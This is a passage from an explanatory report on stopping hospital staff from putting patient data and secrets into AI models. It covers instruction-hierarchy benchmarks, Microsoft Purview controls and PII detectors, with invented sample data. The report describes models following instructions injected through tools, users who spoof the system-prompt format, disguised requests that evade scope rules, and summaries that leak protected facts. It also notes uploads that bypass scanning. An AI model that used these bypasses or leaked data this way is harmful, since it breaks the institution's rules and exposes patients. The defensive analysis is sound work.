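The largest recent measurement is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer. It ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. When the user's request clashed with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's task or restrictions, they followed the user only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

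The test includes both direct and indirect requests to break the rule. In a direct request, the user asks for what the rule forbids, such as a forbidden word. In an indirect one, the user asks for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is forbidden. The nurse with the discharge letter resembles the second user. Nobody has told the model to ignore the hospital's rule, and the model can't detect a conflict until it identifies the letter as being about a real patient.

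A deployer can try stricter wording. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain statement of the rule with a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, and with a third that added a scripted refusal. The stricter versions helped some models but not others, so the hospital has to test the wording on the model it uses, and test it again when the vendor replaces that model.

All of these were single exchanges, and real conversations go on for longer. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models had to keep following constraints over 50 turns. Accuracy declined steadily even with one constraint given at the start, and the decline reached up to 12% in that condition and two others. Models did worse when constraints arrived one after another than when they came all at once. Those constraints appeared in the conversation, where a model might treat them differently from a system prompt. *IHDec*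 (2026) tested system prompts directly and also found a decline. A method that marks each part of the text with its priority worked less well over several turns, and worst when the user had contradicted the system prompt twice. This is probably because the earlier exchanges set a pattern. For example, an assistant that has already rewritten two patient letters has a precedent in the conversation for rewriting the third.

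*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) shows that models can restate their constraints correctly and still break them, so asking the assistant what its rules are proves little about whether it will follow them. A test of the deployment has to include forbidden inputs, and some of them should come late in a long conversation.

The number of rules matters too. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 companies, each with its own policies about allowed and prohibited content, and wrote requests that fell under several policies at once. Nine models mishandled 33.1% of them. The hospital's assistant could get similar requests. A ward manager might ask for a fair schedule and paste a rota that gives one colleague's reason for absence and names a patient. The assistant would have to flag the reason for absence, refuse the patient's name and still help with the schedule.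 This is a good reason to give each assistant only the rows it needs.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, offer a way to test a model against an institution's own rulebook. Their method uses the policy documents and reports several measures instead of one score, including how much compliance continues under pressure and whether the model still follows a rule after someone rephrases it without changing its meaning. A hospital that builds a simpler test will probably use another model to grade the replies, and that model needs checking as well. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a system prompt and a user conflict, judge models tend to prefer the reply that obeys the user. On one set of such conflicts, most of them did worse than random guessing. The hospital should give the grader its rule and ask whether the reply broke it, and a person should grade a sample too.

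### Neighbouring tests: scope and disclosure

Three benchmarks cover problems close to the hospital's, but none measures whether a model objects when users enter data they may not share. *OffTopicEval* tests whether an assistant stays within its assigned scope, and *Doc-PP* and *Access Denied Inc* test whether it discloses protected information in its answers. They still provide evidence about how written rules fail.

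*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open models system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and tested them on general-knowledge questions that each assistant should have declined. Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of them. When another model disguised the same questions in the language of the assistant's field, Qwen's refusals fell to 29%, and Llama-3.3 70B's fell from 70% to 4%. Mistral 24B did best on the disguised questions, refusing 76%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered. Prompts that directed the model back to its instructions helped considerably, and raised Llama-3.3's result by 41%. Deployers can do the same with little effort by having their software repeat the rule next to the user's latest message.

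*Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) tests rules that say "Do not disclose" followed by one fact from a business document. When GPT-5.2 received the pages as images, it leaked the fact 8% of the time when asked for it directly and 26% of the time when asked for a summary that called for it. Gemini 3 Pro leaked it 31% and 47% of the time. In one failure, a model told not to reveal a company's Middle East revenue read the region's share from a pie chart and multiplied it by the total. Leaks fell when the researchers made the model break its draft answer into single statements, check each against the rule and keep only those that passed. This cut Gemini 3 Flash's leaks from 65% to 31%, but its answers also covered less of what they should have. The test is harsh because the researchers wrote summary questions that nobody could answer fully without the protected fact. A similar check might work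 for inputs. A model that examines a letter line by line before starting the task is less likely to overlook the patient number at the bottom.

*Access Denied Inc* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested prompts that contained rules about roles. Employees of an imaginary company could see their own records, and supervisors and the HR department could see other people's. Grok-2, the best of seven now-outdated models, handled 65% of the unauthorised requests correctly. GPT-4o gave supervisors the right answer only 59% of the time, although they were entitled to it. When users lied about who they were, in text that imitated the format of the system prompt, no model got more than 51% right. Newer models would presumably score higher, but unlike the hospital's login system, they still couldn't verify who is asking.

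### A check outside the model

Microsoft Purview is a set of compliance tools that includes data loss prevention for Copilot. Its check on prompts doesn't rely on the model's obedience. Microsoft describes the sequence in its announcement of the feature:

1. An administrator selects "sensitive information types", such as credit card or passport numbers, and sets how certain a match must be and how many matches the rule needs. In the guided setup, the rule starts in simulation mode, so the administrator can review what it would have caught before it blocks anyone.
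2. An employee submits a prompt, and the software scans the text before Copilot processes it.
3. If the scan finds a match, Copilot gives no answer and doesn't use the text to search the organisation's files or the web.
4. The employee sees a message that company policy prevents the request.
5. Administrators receive an alert with the rule, the type of information and the context of the attempt.

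A milder version blocks only the web search. Copilot still answers from internal sources, but the sensitive text doesn't go to an outside search provider. This suits data that the organisation's contract with Microsoft covers but that its policy forbids sharing with anyone else.

The fifth step makes the check report prohibited inputs as well as block them. Microsoft's documentation describes an administrator role that can edit these rules but can't read prompts or responses. A hospital that wants its staff to trust the assistant should use that role.

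The check can only find information that someone has defined in advance. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) counts over 300 ready-made types of sensitive information, most of which are detected by matching patterns. An organisation can add its own, and Microsoft gives the example of the code name of a secret merger. A rule using that type would block any prompt that contains the name, but not one that refers to "the company we're about to buy". Purview can also learn the layout of a standard form from samples, a technique called document fingerprinting, but the software didn't accept such a type when the site tried to use it in a rule for Copilot prompts during the preview.

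A larger gap is that, according to Microsoft, the check reads the text in the prompt but can't scan files uploaded with it. It stops the nurse from pasting in a letter that contains a listed identity number, but not from uploading the same letter as a file. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, a review of Microsoft's announcements dated 1 December, reports that uploaded and linked files will remain unscanned until a promised preview arrives, and that most of the announced features enter preview in January 2027. He also advises organisations to retest their rules after Microsoft updates its built-in types, because more precise detection will change what the rules match.

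### Rules that follow a label

Purview has a separate control for files and emails that Copilot would otherwise fetch by itself. It uses sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Highly Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a document. The administrator chooses which labels to restrict, and Copilot leaves the content of items with those labels out of its answers. Employees can still open the items themselves. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that the notice employees see when content is withheld can now link to the organisation's own guidance, where the organisation could explain the rule and say whom to ask.

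A label-based rule can recognise a confidential strategy paper that contains no number or keyword, but only if somebody has labelled it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for unlabelled sensitive items, expected in January 2027. However, the control covers answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant and still requires the files to have been classified beforehand.

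Even labelled items are not fully protected. Copilot can still list a blocked file among its citations, so a revealing title remains visible. According to Microsoft's documentation, the control does not cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025, and it covers only files in Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to all storage locations, including local devices, from mid-April. Microsoft revised the timeline again in June, so an administrator should test the control on a local file before relying on it.

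*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) compares this control with stronger ones. A label can encrypt a file without granting the right to extract its text, which stops Copilot from summarising it anywhere but also stops people from copying from it. Another label setting turns off Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but leaves the content available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. Bertram recommends encryption for the few files that no machine should ever read.

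The label-based control failed in January 2026. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft acknowledged that a code fault was causing Copilot Chat to process emails labelled confidential. The company identified the problem on 21 January, tracked it as CW1226324 and later deployed a fix. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also reports that organisations' rules had no effect in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. In a statement carried by the American radio station WFMD, Microsoft said users had written the affected emails themselves and kept them in those folders in the desktop version of Outlook.

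The fault did occur, but it was narrower than some headlines suggested. Administrators had set up the rules correctly, and nothing on the screen would have shown them that the rules had stopped working. A test with one labelled file in SharePoint would have passed throughout. A better routine is to put a harmless labelled item in every place Copilot can access, including the drafts folder, and ask for a summary of each one every month.

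### Which rules go where

A system prompt suits rules that depend on what the text means or what the user wants done with it. The absence rule in the hospital's table is an example, because pattern matching can't distinguish a colleague's illness from the user's own. An occasional miss does limited harm, since the assistant only flags these inputs. The rule about suppliers' marks also belongs in the prompt, because the marks are worded in many ways and the assistant has to ask a question and wait for the answer.

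A filter should catch passwords and API keys, because they have a recognisable form, the rule has no exceptions, and one miss can do serious damage. A filter also gives the same result on turn 50 as on turn 1, and users can't change that result by arguing. The login system should enforce rules about who may use which tool, and rules about whole documents should rely on labels if the institution applies them reliably.

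Patient information needs both a filter, which can look for the hospital's patient numbers, and the model, which can recognise a letter that identifies someone by occupation, village and rare disease. Because the filter acts first, it also blocks teaching material in which an invented patient has a realistic number, before the model can apply the exception in the system prompt. The hospital should therefore keep the filter's patterns narrow, or give its teachers a reserved range of fake numbers that the filter ignores.

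A second check catches more forbidden messages but also adds false alarms. The check in the earlier example caught 40 of 50 forbidden messages in a week and wrongly flagged 38 of 950 permitted ones. Suppose the system prompt alone would catch 70% of the forbidden messages and wrongly stop 3% of the permitted ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, together they would catch 47 of the 50, and false alarms would rise from 38 to about 65. That assumption is optimistic, because an oddly worded letter may well get past both. Catching the extra messages is probably worth the additional false alarms for patient records, but not for rotas.

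None of this covers the nurse's personal account, so the hospital needs a check on the device. Microsoft has announced one for its Edge for Business browser that can log or block file uploads to consumer AI sites on Windows computers the organisation manages.

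## Detecting personal data and secrets in a prompt

A filter can enforce a rule about patients or passwords only if it can find them in ordinary writing. Suppose the nurse pastes this invented message into the hospital's general assistant:

> Please rewrite this for the family in plain language. Fenna Jorritsma, born 14 March 1951, patient number 4471902, went home today to 12 Kerkstraat. She has a rare clotting disorder. Her son will pay the deposit with card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and his email is p.jorritsma@example.com. To upload the letter, use the portal password tulip-harbour-22. For questions, the family can ring the hospital switchboard on 555 0142.

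The hospital would want a detector to find eight items: the name, birth date, patient number, address, diagnosis, card number, email address and password. The switchboard number is public, so the detector should ignore it. Detectors search for these items in four main ways, and many products combine two or more.

### Patterns, checksums and keywords

The oldest method is to describe an item's format with a regular expression, a pattern that text can be checked against. The expression for an email address matches a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name, so it would find the son's address.

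Shape is weaker evidence for numbers, because sixteen digits could be a payment card or an order number. Card numbers also contain a checksum, which a detector can verify. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10, and for the card in the message it is 30. This check rules out about 90% of random sixteen-digit numbers. Some order numbers still pass, and *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of one with the same sixteen digits as this card.

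The patient number has no checksum, and seven digits could mean almost anything, so a rule for it needs a nearby keyword such as "patient number". Requiring a keyword reduces false alarms but also causes misses. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, measured how often such words appear in a multilingual benchmark. They examined texts in which both the benchmark's labels and their own stricter labels marked a card, driving licence, passport, social security or tax number. Only 54% of these texts contained a word naming the category, so requiring one would miss almost half. Looser words such as "ID" or "payment" appeared in 80% of them, but also in 27.5% of the texts that the stricter labels rejected.

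Patterns would miss Fenna Jorritsma's name and diagnosis, and they would probably miss the address unless someone had listed "straat" as a street ending. They would also flag the switchboard's number, because a public phone number has the same format as a private one. But they need no special hardware, and an administrator can see why a rule matched. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026) notes that most detection in corporate DLP products still relies on regular expressions or keywords.

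### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. A model learns from labelled sentences, so it can recognise "Fenna Jorritsma" as a person from the capital letters and surrounding words, even if it has never processed that name. It would probably mark "Kerkstraat" as a place. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a model with patterns, so it would have a good chance of finding the name, email address and card number. It would still miss the diagnosis and probably the password. An ordinary name recogniser also marks every person, including the author of a textbook the nurse quotes.

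GLiNER, a family of small models, lets the user name the types of data to find in plain words, such as "patient number" or "medical condition", instead of relying on a fixed list. The model returns the stretches of text that match a label closely enough, so a hospital can add a type without training anything. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a version tuned for 42 types of personal data and secrets on only 4,910 synthetic texts. Its labels can overlap, so if a web address contains an access token, the model can mark both, and software can then remove only the token.

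This flexibility can slow detection because popular GLiNER versions process the labels together with every input, as Hsu and Berlin point out. A longer and more careful definition therefore makes every check slower.

### Privacy Filter, a trained token classifier

A token classifier assigns a label to every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is the best-documented one. OpenAI (2026) published its first model card, a description of the model and its tests, on 22 April, and de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, expanded it in August. The licence lets anyone download, adapt and sell products built on the model. It has eight categories:

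| Category | What it covers | In the nurse's message |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Names, and usernames that identify someone | Fenna Jorritsma |
| Private address | Locations associated with a private person | 12 Kerkstraat |
| Private email | Personal or identifying email addresses | The son's address |
| Private phone | Phone numbers of private people | None |
| Private URL | Web or IP addresses that identify someone or are meant for a private audience | None |
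| Private date | Birth dates and other identifying dates | 14 March 1951 |
| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers | The card number, and probably the patient number |
| Secret | Passwords, API keys and other credentials | The portal password |

The diagnosis fits none of them. The switchboard number should pass, because the model is meant to distinguish private information from public information in the same format. OpenAI presents this as an advantage over pattern matching. However, OpenAI defines what counts as "private", and a deployer can't change that definition with an instruction. UWV forbids its staff to share even company names, so it would have to train the model further.

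OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token, as it did with its open gpt-oss models. It then replaced the layer that predicts tokens with one that scores labels, and changed the model to use the text on both sides of each token. Finally, it trained the converted model on labelled examples. The converted model has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them for each token, and can label 128,000 tokens in a single pass.

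Privacy Filter also has to mark where each item starts and stops, so every category has four tags: begin, inside, end and single. If each group of digits is one token, the correct tags for the card number are begin, inside, inside, end. A one-token password gets the tag single. Eight categories with four tags each make 32 classes, and a background tag for everything else makes 33.

The model produces 33 scores for each token. Simply choosing the highest score each time can give an impossible sequence, as with these invented probabilities for the card number:

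| Group of digits | Most probable tag | Next most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 4111 | Begin, 0.90 | Single, 0.05 |
| 1111 | Inside, 0.90 | End, 0.05 |
| 1111 | Background, 0.50 | Inside, 0.45 |
| 1111 | End, 0.90 | Single, 0.05 |

Choosing token by token gives begin, inside, background, end. That is not a valid item, and software that masked it would leave four digits visible. Privacy Filter instead uses constrained Viterbi decoding, a procedure that finds the best complete sequence among those that obey the rules. After begin or inside, the next tag must be inside or end of the same category. After background, end or single, it must be background, begin or single. The score of a sequence of tags *y* is

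score(*y*) = start(*y*₁) + Σ *m*(*y*ₜ) + Σ *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + end(*y*ₙ),

where *m* is the model's score for a tag, *b* is a bias for moving from one tag to the next, and the start and end terms apply to the first and last tags. Suppose all the biases for allowed moves are zero and *m* is the logarithm of the probability. Comparing sums is then the same as multiplying probabilities. Begin, inside, inside, end scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.33. Begin, end, background, single is also legal and leaves out the third group, but it scores only about 0.001. The decoder therefore marks the whole card number.

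An administrator can also use the biases to trade precision for recall. The six biases control how readily the decoder stays in the background, enters an item, continues it, closes it and moves on. Lowering the bias for staying in the background makes the filter mark more items and longer ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Raising it has the opposite effect. Because the same six biases apply to every category, a hospital can't use them to be stricter about passwords than about phone numbers.

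Other companies have adopted this design. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* has nine categories and therefore 37 classes, and decodes them the same way. It also produces one sensitivity score for the whole conversation, which suits a check that only decides whether to flag it.

### Asking a general model for a list

A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs* (Dupuy and Gupta, 2026) describes such a system at Amazon. The prompt defines fifteen categories in one line each, specifies what not to flag, can include examples, and ends with the text to check. The model returns a list of items, each with its type and exact wording. Ordinary software then searches the text for each item to find its position, because language models are unreliable at counting characters. The software also corrects labels that are nearly right, such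 as "EMAIL" instead of "CONTACT_INFO".

This is the only one of the four methods that could plausibly find all eight items and ignore the switchboard number without training on personal data. The hospital would list diagnoses as data to find and its public phone numbers as data to ignore. Dupuy and Gupta tested how well models use a prompt to detect new types of data, including job titles, company names and cryptocurrency addresses. With the original prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had an F1 of 12.1% on these types. Adding definitions and a few examples raised it to 73.3% and slightly raised the score on ordinary personal data.

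The method is slower, taking 0.4 to 15 seconds per text depending on the model. The model doing the listing also receives the whole message, so the hospital should run it on servers it controls or under a contract that covers patient data. An open model can perform almost as well as the best one, since in the same tests gpt-oss-20b scored 81.6% on self-managed servers and the top model, Mistral Large 3, scored 83.1%.

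### Privacy Filter in OpenAI's own tests

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on synthetic personal data in six languages (PII-Masking-300k), on program code with real and fake credentials (CredData), and on medical consultations and legal questions (SPY). They counted tokens:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| CredData | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 |
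| SPY, before tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, after tuning on 10% of its training data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

The card also gives a higher F1 of 0.974 for PII-Masking-300k. To get it, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review items that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not labelled, and stopped counting about 10,000 of them as errors. It did not correct for items the filter had missed, because GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of those. Correcting only false positives can hardly lower the score, so 0.960 is the fairer figure.

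On code, the filter found nearly all the credentials, but one in four of the tokens it marked was not part of a real credential. According to the card, the filter can mistake hashes, placeholders and sample keys for secrets, and can miss credentials in new formats. A developer who often pastes configuration files would see many needless warnings.

Precision on SPY is low partly because the dataset labels only the personal data of the person asking the question, so marking anyone else's counts as an error. The hospital would want the filter to mark the son's email address. The recall of 0.795 is more worrying, because it reflects items that the filter missed, many of them unusual account numbers. Tuning on 1% of the training data raised F1 to 0.879, and tuning on 10% raised it to 0.962. Some of that gain must come from learning SPY's convention about whose data counts. The test questions also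 came from the same collection as the training data, so a hospital that tunes the filter on 200 of its own letters should expect an improvement but not necessarily an F1 of 0.962.

### Cue words, languages and odd formatting

Privacy Filter depends heavily on cues that precede an item and indicate what it is. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote simple English examples with a cue such as "This is my home landline number" before the number, then moved the cue after the item or removed it. The table shows recall.

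| Category | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

Some misses in the last column are not faults, since a person who saw only eleven digits couldn't tell whether they were a phone number either. But people do paste passwords without saying what they are, and the filter missed nearly two thirds of those. Even with the word "password" in front, as in the nurse's message, it missed almost three in ten.

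The cue also has to be close to the number. In another test, an early sentence defined "marigold" as an electricity account number, and the number itself appeared much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such cases, but the architecture also limits the distance. Each of the model's eight layers lets a token draw on 128 tokens on either side, so a cue can influence labels at most 1,024 tokens away, which is roughly two pages. If a user pasted a long list under the heading "Patient numbers", the model would have to label the rows beyond that distance without using the heading.

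Results by language varied less than one might fear. F1 on PII-Masking-300k ranged from 0.914 for Dutch to 0.934 for English. On synthetic texts in 13 further languages it ranged from 0.758 for Hausa to 0.933 for Portuguese, and most scores were near 0.88. The cue-word examples were harder. With the cue in front, recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages. (The card's two figures for English, 0.956 here and 0.863 in the test above, come from sets of the same size, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

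Unusual formatting reduced performance more. Recall dropped to 0.631 when extra spaces split an item and to 0.674 when digits were written as words, but stayed at 0.976 when an address used "[dot]" instead of a full stop. Line breaks, which are common in text copied from a PDF, reduced precision to 0.453 because the filter mistook fragments of a broken web address for people's names. Precision was 0.273 for items in the phonetic alphabet, because "charlie" and "oscar" are also names. Some of these sets were small, with between 24 and 270 examples, so the results are more reliable for identifying weak spots than for ranking them.

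### Why other tests give lower scores

The method of counting explains much of the difference between a score of 0.96 and the scores other researchers report. Suppose an address has four tokens and the detector marks three. Scoring by token gives 100% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of about 0.86. Scoring by exact span requires the marked item to start and stop in the right places, so the correct address counts as a miss, the shortened one counts as a false positive, and F1 is zero. Token counting also gives long items more weight, so an access key of twenty tokens counts as much as twenty one-token names. On CredData, Privacy Filter's F1 falls from 0.842 by token to 0.617 by exact span.

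Which figure matters depends on what the deployer will do with the result. Detecting three of the four tokens in an address is enough for a warning, but masking only those three would leave part of the address in the text.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model without tuning on 32 datasets in 14 languages and scored exact spans. Six of the English datasets contain personal data, and on those he compared it with Presidio, a general version of GLiNER from 2024 and GPT-4o:

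| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (synthetic profiles) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (synthetic documents) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (finance) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

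Privacy Filter beat Presidio on every dataset in this table, but by a wide margin only on AI4Privacy, which resembles the set on which OpenAI reported 0.960. GPT-4o did much better on the medical and legal questions, which are closest to what a nurse or lawyer would paste. In the medical set, it found 95% of the items, while Privacy Filter found 82%. Uppala suggests that GPT-4o recovers data outside Privacy Filter's eight categories but gets boundaries wrong in highly structured text. He did not test this explanation.

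Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40–55% outside finance, but he means one minus precision, not the usual false-positive rate. On Nemotron, Kiji and SPY, Privacy Filter's precision was between 0.31 and 0.54, so roughly half to two thirds of its marks failed the exact-match test, including marks with slightly wrong boundaries.

Zaratiana and colleagues also tested Privacy Filter on SPY and got F1 scores of only 0.360 on legal text and 0.386 on medical text. Their own GLiNER2-PII reached 0.475 and 0.467. They used 100 documents from each half of SPY, whereas Uppala used 2,000. Privacy Filter's F1 on SPY is therefore 0.545, about 0.46 or about 0.37, depending on the sample, the matching rule and how researchers map one set of categories onto another. A vendor's single F1 score means little without those details.

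The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's measured recall. AI4Privacy labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the benchmark so that such items no longer counted. Their detector's recall for social security numbers was 0.237 under the old labels and 0.923 under the new ones, for the same output. They had trained it on labels of the new kind, which gives it an advantage under the new labels. When they asked GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 to judge a sample of the disputed items, the models agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time, respectively, but an institution still has to decide for itself what counts as a passport number.

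### Names, addresses and scripts

On Kiji's English customer-support messages, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.975 for emails and 0.920 for phone numbers, but 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. Email addresses contain an @ sign and look the same in every country, whereas names have no such marker, can also be ordinary words, and follow different conventions in different cultures. Addresses also have unclear boundaries. A detector could reasonably mark "12 Kerkstraat" alone or include the postcode, town and country, but only one of these counts as correct under exact-span scoring. Names have this problem to a lesser degree, because some datasets label first names and surnames separately and others label the whole name.

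Emails have less of an advantage in text about several people. Privacy Filter's F1 for emails was only about 0.5 on SPY, where marking anyone other than the question's author lowers the score.

Uppala also reports a sharp drop outside the Latin alphabet, with an F1 of 0.038 for names in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. He rules out the explanation that the model breaks these scripts into too many pieces, because Hindi words break into more pieces than Farsi words, yet Hindi scored 0.268. But this test used encyclopedic and news text, which names many public figures, and Privacy Filter is designed to leave them unmarked. Even English scored only 0.397. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Arabic reached 0.878 and Russian 0.895. A hospital with many Ukrainian patients can't rely on either result and should test the filter on letters written in Ukrainian.

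The evidence is better for the larger European languages. Privacy Filter scored between 0.534 and 0.645 on customer-support messages in French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Danish, about the same as in English. Presidio scored 0.430 in English and about 0.37 in German and Spanish.

### Newer models, and data that is hypothetical or already redacted

GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors do better relative to the specialised detectors. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages and tests five detectors on 1,000 of its records. The table gives F1 when any overlapping span of the right type counts as correct, F1 when the span must match exactly, and recall on highly sensitive items such as health, religion, criminal offences and birth dates.

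| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall, highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The two general models led in all 25 languages. Privacy Filter lost two thirds of its score when boundaries had to be exact, so it often found the right place but marked too much or too little. Its recall on sensitive items overstates its ability, because much of that recall comes from broad labels such as "account number". It still has trouble with items like religion, for which it has no category. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic text may help the general models, because a person's religion tends to be plainer in a generated record than in a real one.

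Dupuy and Gupta found a much smaller gap. In their tests on five public datasets, Privacy Filter had an exact-span F1 of 80.7%, while general models ranged from 74.9% to 83.1%. They scored each detector only on the types listed as supported, whereas REDACT tests all 51. Together, the results suggest that Privacy Filter is competitive on the items it was built to find and general models are far ahead on everything else. Stronger general models have appeared since both tests, so the gap on unusual items is probably wider now.

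REDACT also labels each item as complete, partial (an initial and a surname, or the last four digits of a number) or obscured. Presidio found 23% of the complete items and 2% of the partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The two models' advantage on partial items matters because "J. Smith, card ending 8473" can still identify someone.

REDACT's scores for obscured items need careful interpretation. REDACT counts it as correct when a detector marks placeholders such as "[NAME]", which is useful for studying how documents were redacted but is a false alarm when checking prompts. A nurse who has replaced the patient's name with "[NAME]" has done what the hospital asked and should not get a warning. The same group includes names that a scanner has garbled but a person can still read, and those should trigger a warning. A detector with high recall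 on this group would therefore catch the readable names but also raise false alarms on placeholders. Privacy Filter is designed not to mark placeholders, which suits the hospital better.

Hypothetical items raise a similar problem. If the nurse asks how to enter the birth date of a patient "who was born on, say, 14 March 1951", the date belongs to nobody, but a pattern would still flag it. REDACT labels such items separately from real disclosures, but Vats and colleagues break down their results by form and sensitivity, not by this label, so the results don't show which detectors can tell hypothetical items from real ones. A hospital that uses invented patients for teaching should include some of them in its own test set.

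### Cost, and combining the methods

Hsu and Berlin timed several detectors on one graphics processor. Privacy Filter took a median of 174 milliseconds per text and needed about 6 GB of memory. Two GLiNER models took 27 and 77 milliseconds. Cisco's own detector took 20 milliseconds and a third of a GB, but it covers only twelve kinds of structured identifier and no names or addresses. Any of these is fast enough for someone waiting in a chat window. But on the cheaper rented server that Dupuy and Gupta used, Privacy Filter took about two seconds.

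A filter's size matters more if it runs on the user's device. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter can run in a web browser, but Groot and Coristine (2026) object in *Introducing Rampart* that it is a download of about 2.8 GB. Their own browser-based filter, built for the US government's National Design Studio, uses regular expressions to find social security and other identity numbers, and a small language model to find names and street addresses. This division fits the evidence well, since regular expressions need little computation and are accurate for items with a fixed form, but are useless for names.

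The hospital could extend the same arrangement. Patterns would catch the card number, the email address and the patient number, whose format the hospital knows. A token classifier would look for names, addresses, dates and passwords. A general model on the hospital's own servers would examine messages that the faster checks leave uncertain, and would look for diagnoses. If the hospital treats some items more strictly than others, it also needs to check that each detected item has the right category. In one of Hsu and Berlin's German examples, one GLiNER model labelled a credit card number a tax number and another labelled it a phone number.

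The recall a detector needs depends on how many sensitive items a message contains and on whether the filter blocks the message or masks the items. Blocking requires finding only one item, so a detector that finds each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, would miss the nurse's message, which has eight, about 0.07% of the time. The same detector would miss 40% of log files that contain a single API key. If the filter masks items instead, it has to find all of them, and even 98% recall for each would leave at least one of the eight unmasked in about 15% of messages like the nurse's.

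An institution can also train a detector on its own text. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, overtook untuned Privacy Filter after 500 labelled examples on AI4Privacy, and after only 100 on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish. With so few examples it is better to label text simply as personal or not, which gave an F1 of 0.634 at 100 examples, against 0.360 with 17 separate types. On medical text from SPY, the model needed about 1,000 examples to pass Privacy Filter and never got above 0.477, compared with the 0.962 that OpenAI reports after tuning its own model. The two results were scored differently, but Uppala's model also went through its examples only three times, while OpenAI's best run on 10% of the data took 39 passes. If a detector trained this way performs poorly, it is worth training for longer before concluding that the method doesn't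 work.

For hospital letters, adding more detectors may help as much as improving one. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which Maier and colleagues ran fifteen detectors, including a rule engine and a tagger for German, over clinical text. Maier concludes that replacing identifiers has become very safe if the ensemble is large enough. Removing a few harmless words usually does little damage to a letter that researchers will study later, but refusing a message because one of fifteen detectors flagged "Parkinson" as a patient's name does much more harm.

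## Judging confidential material that has no fixed pattern

A detector can find a card number by its form and a patient's name by the words around it. Much of what institutions forbid offers neither clue. Suppose the finance director's secretary pastes this invented memo into the hospital's general assistant and asks for a meeting agenda:

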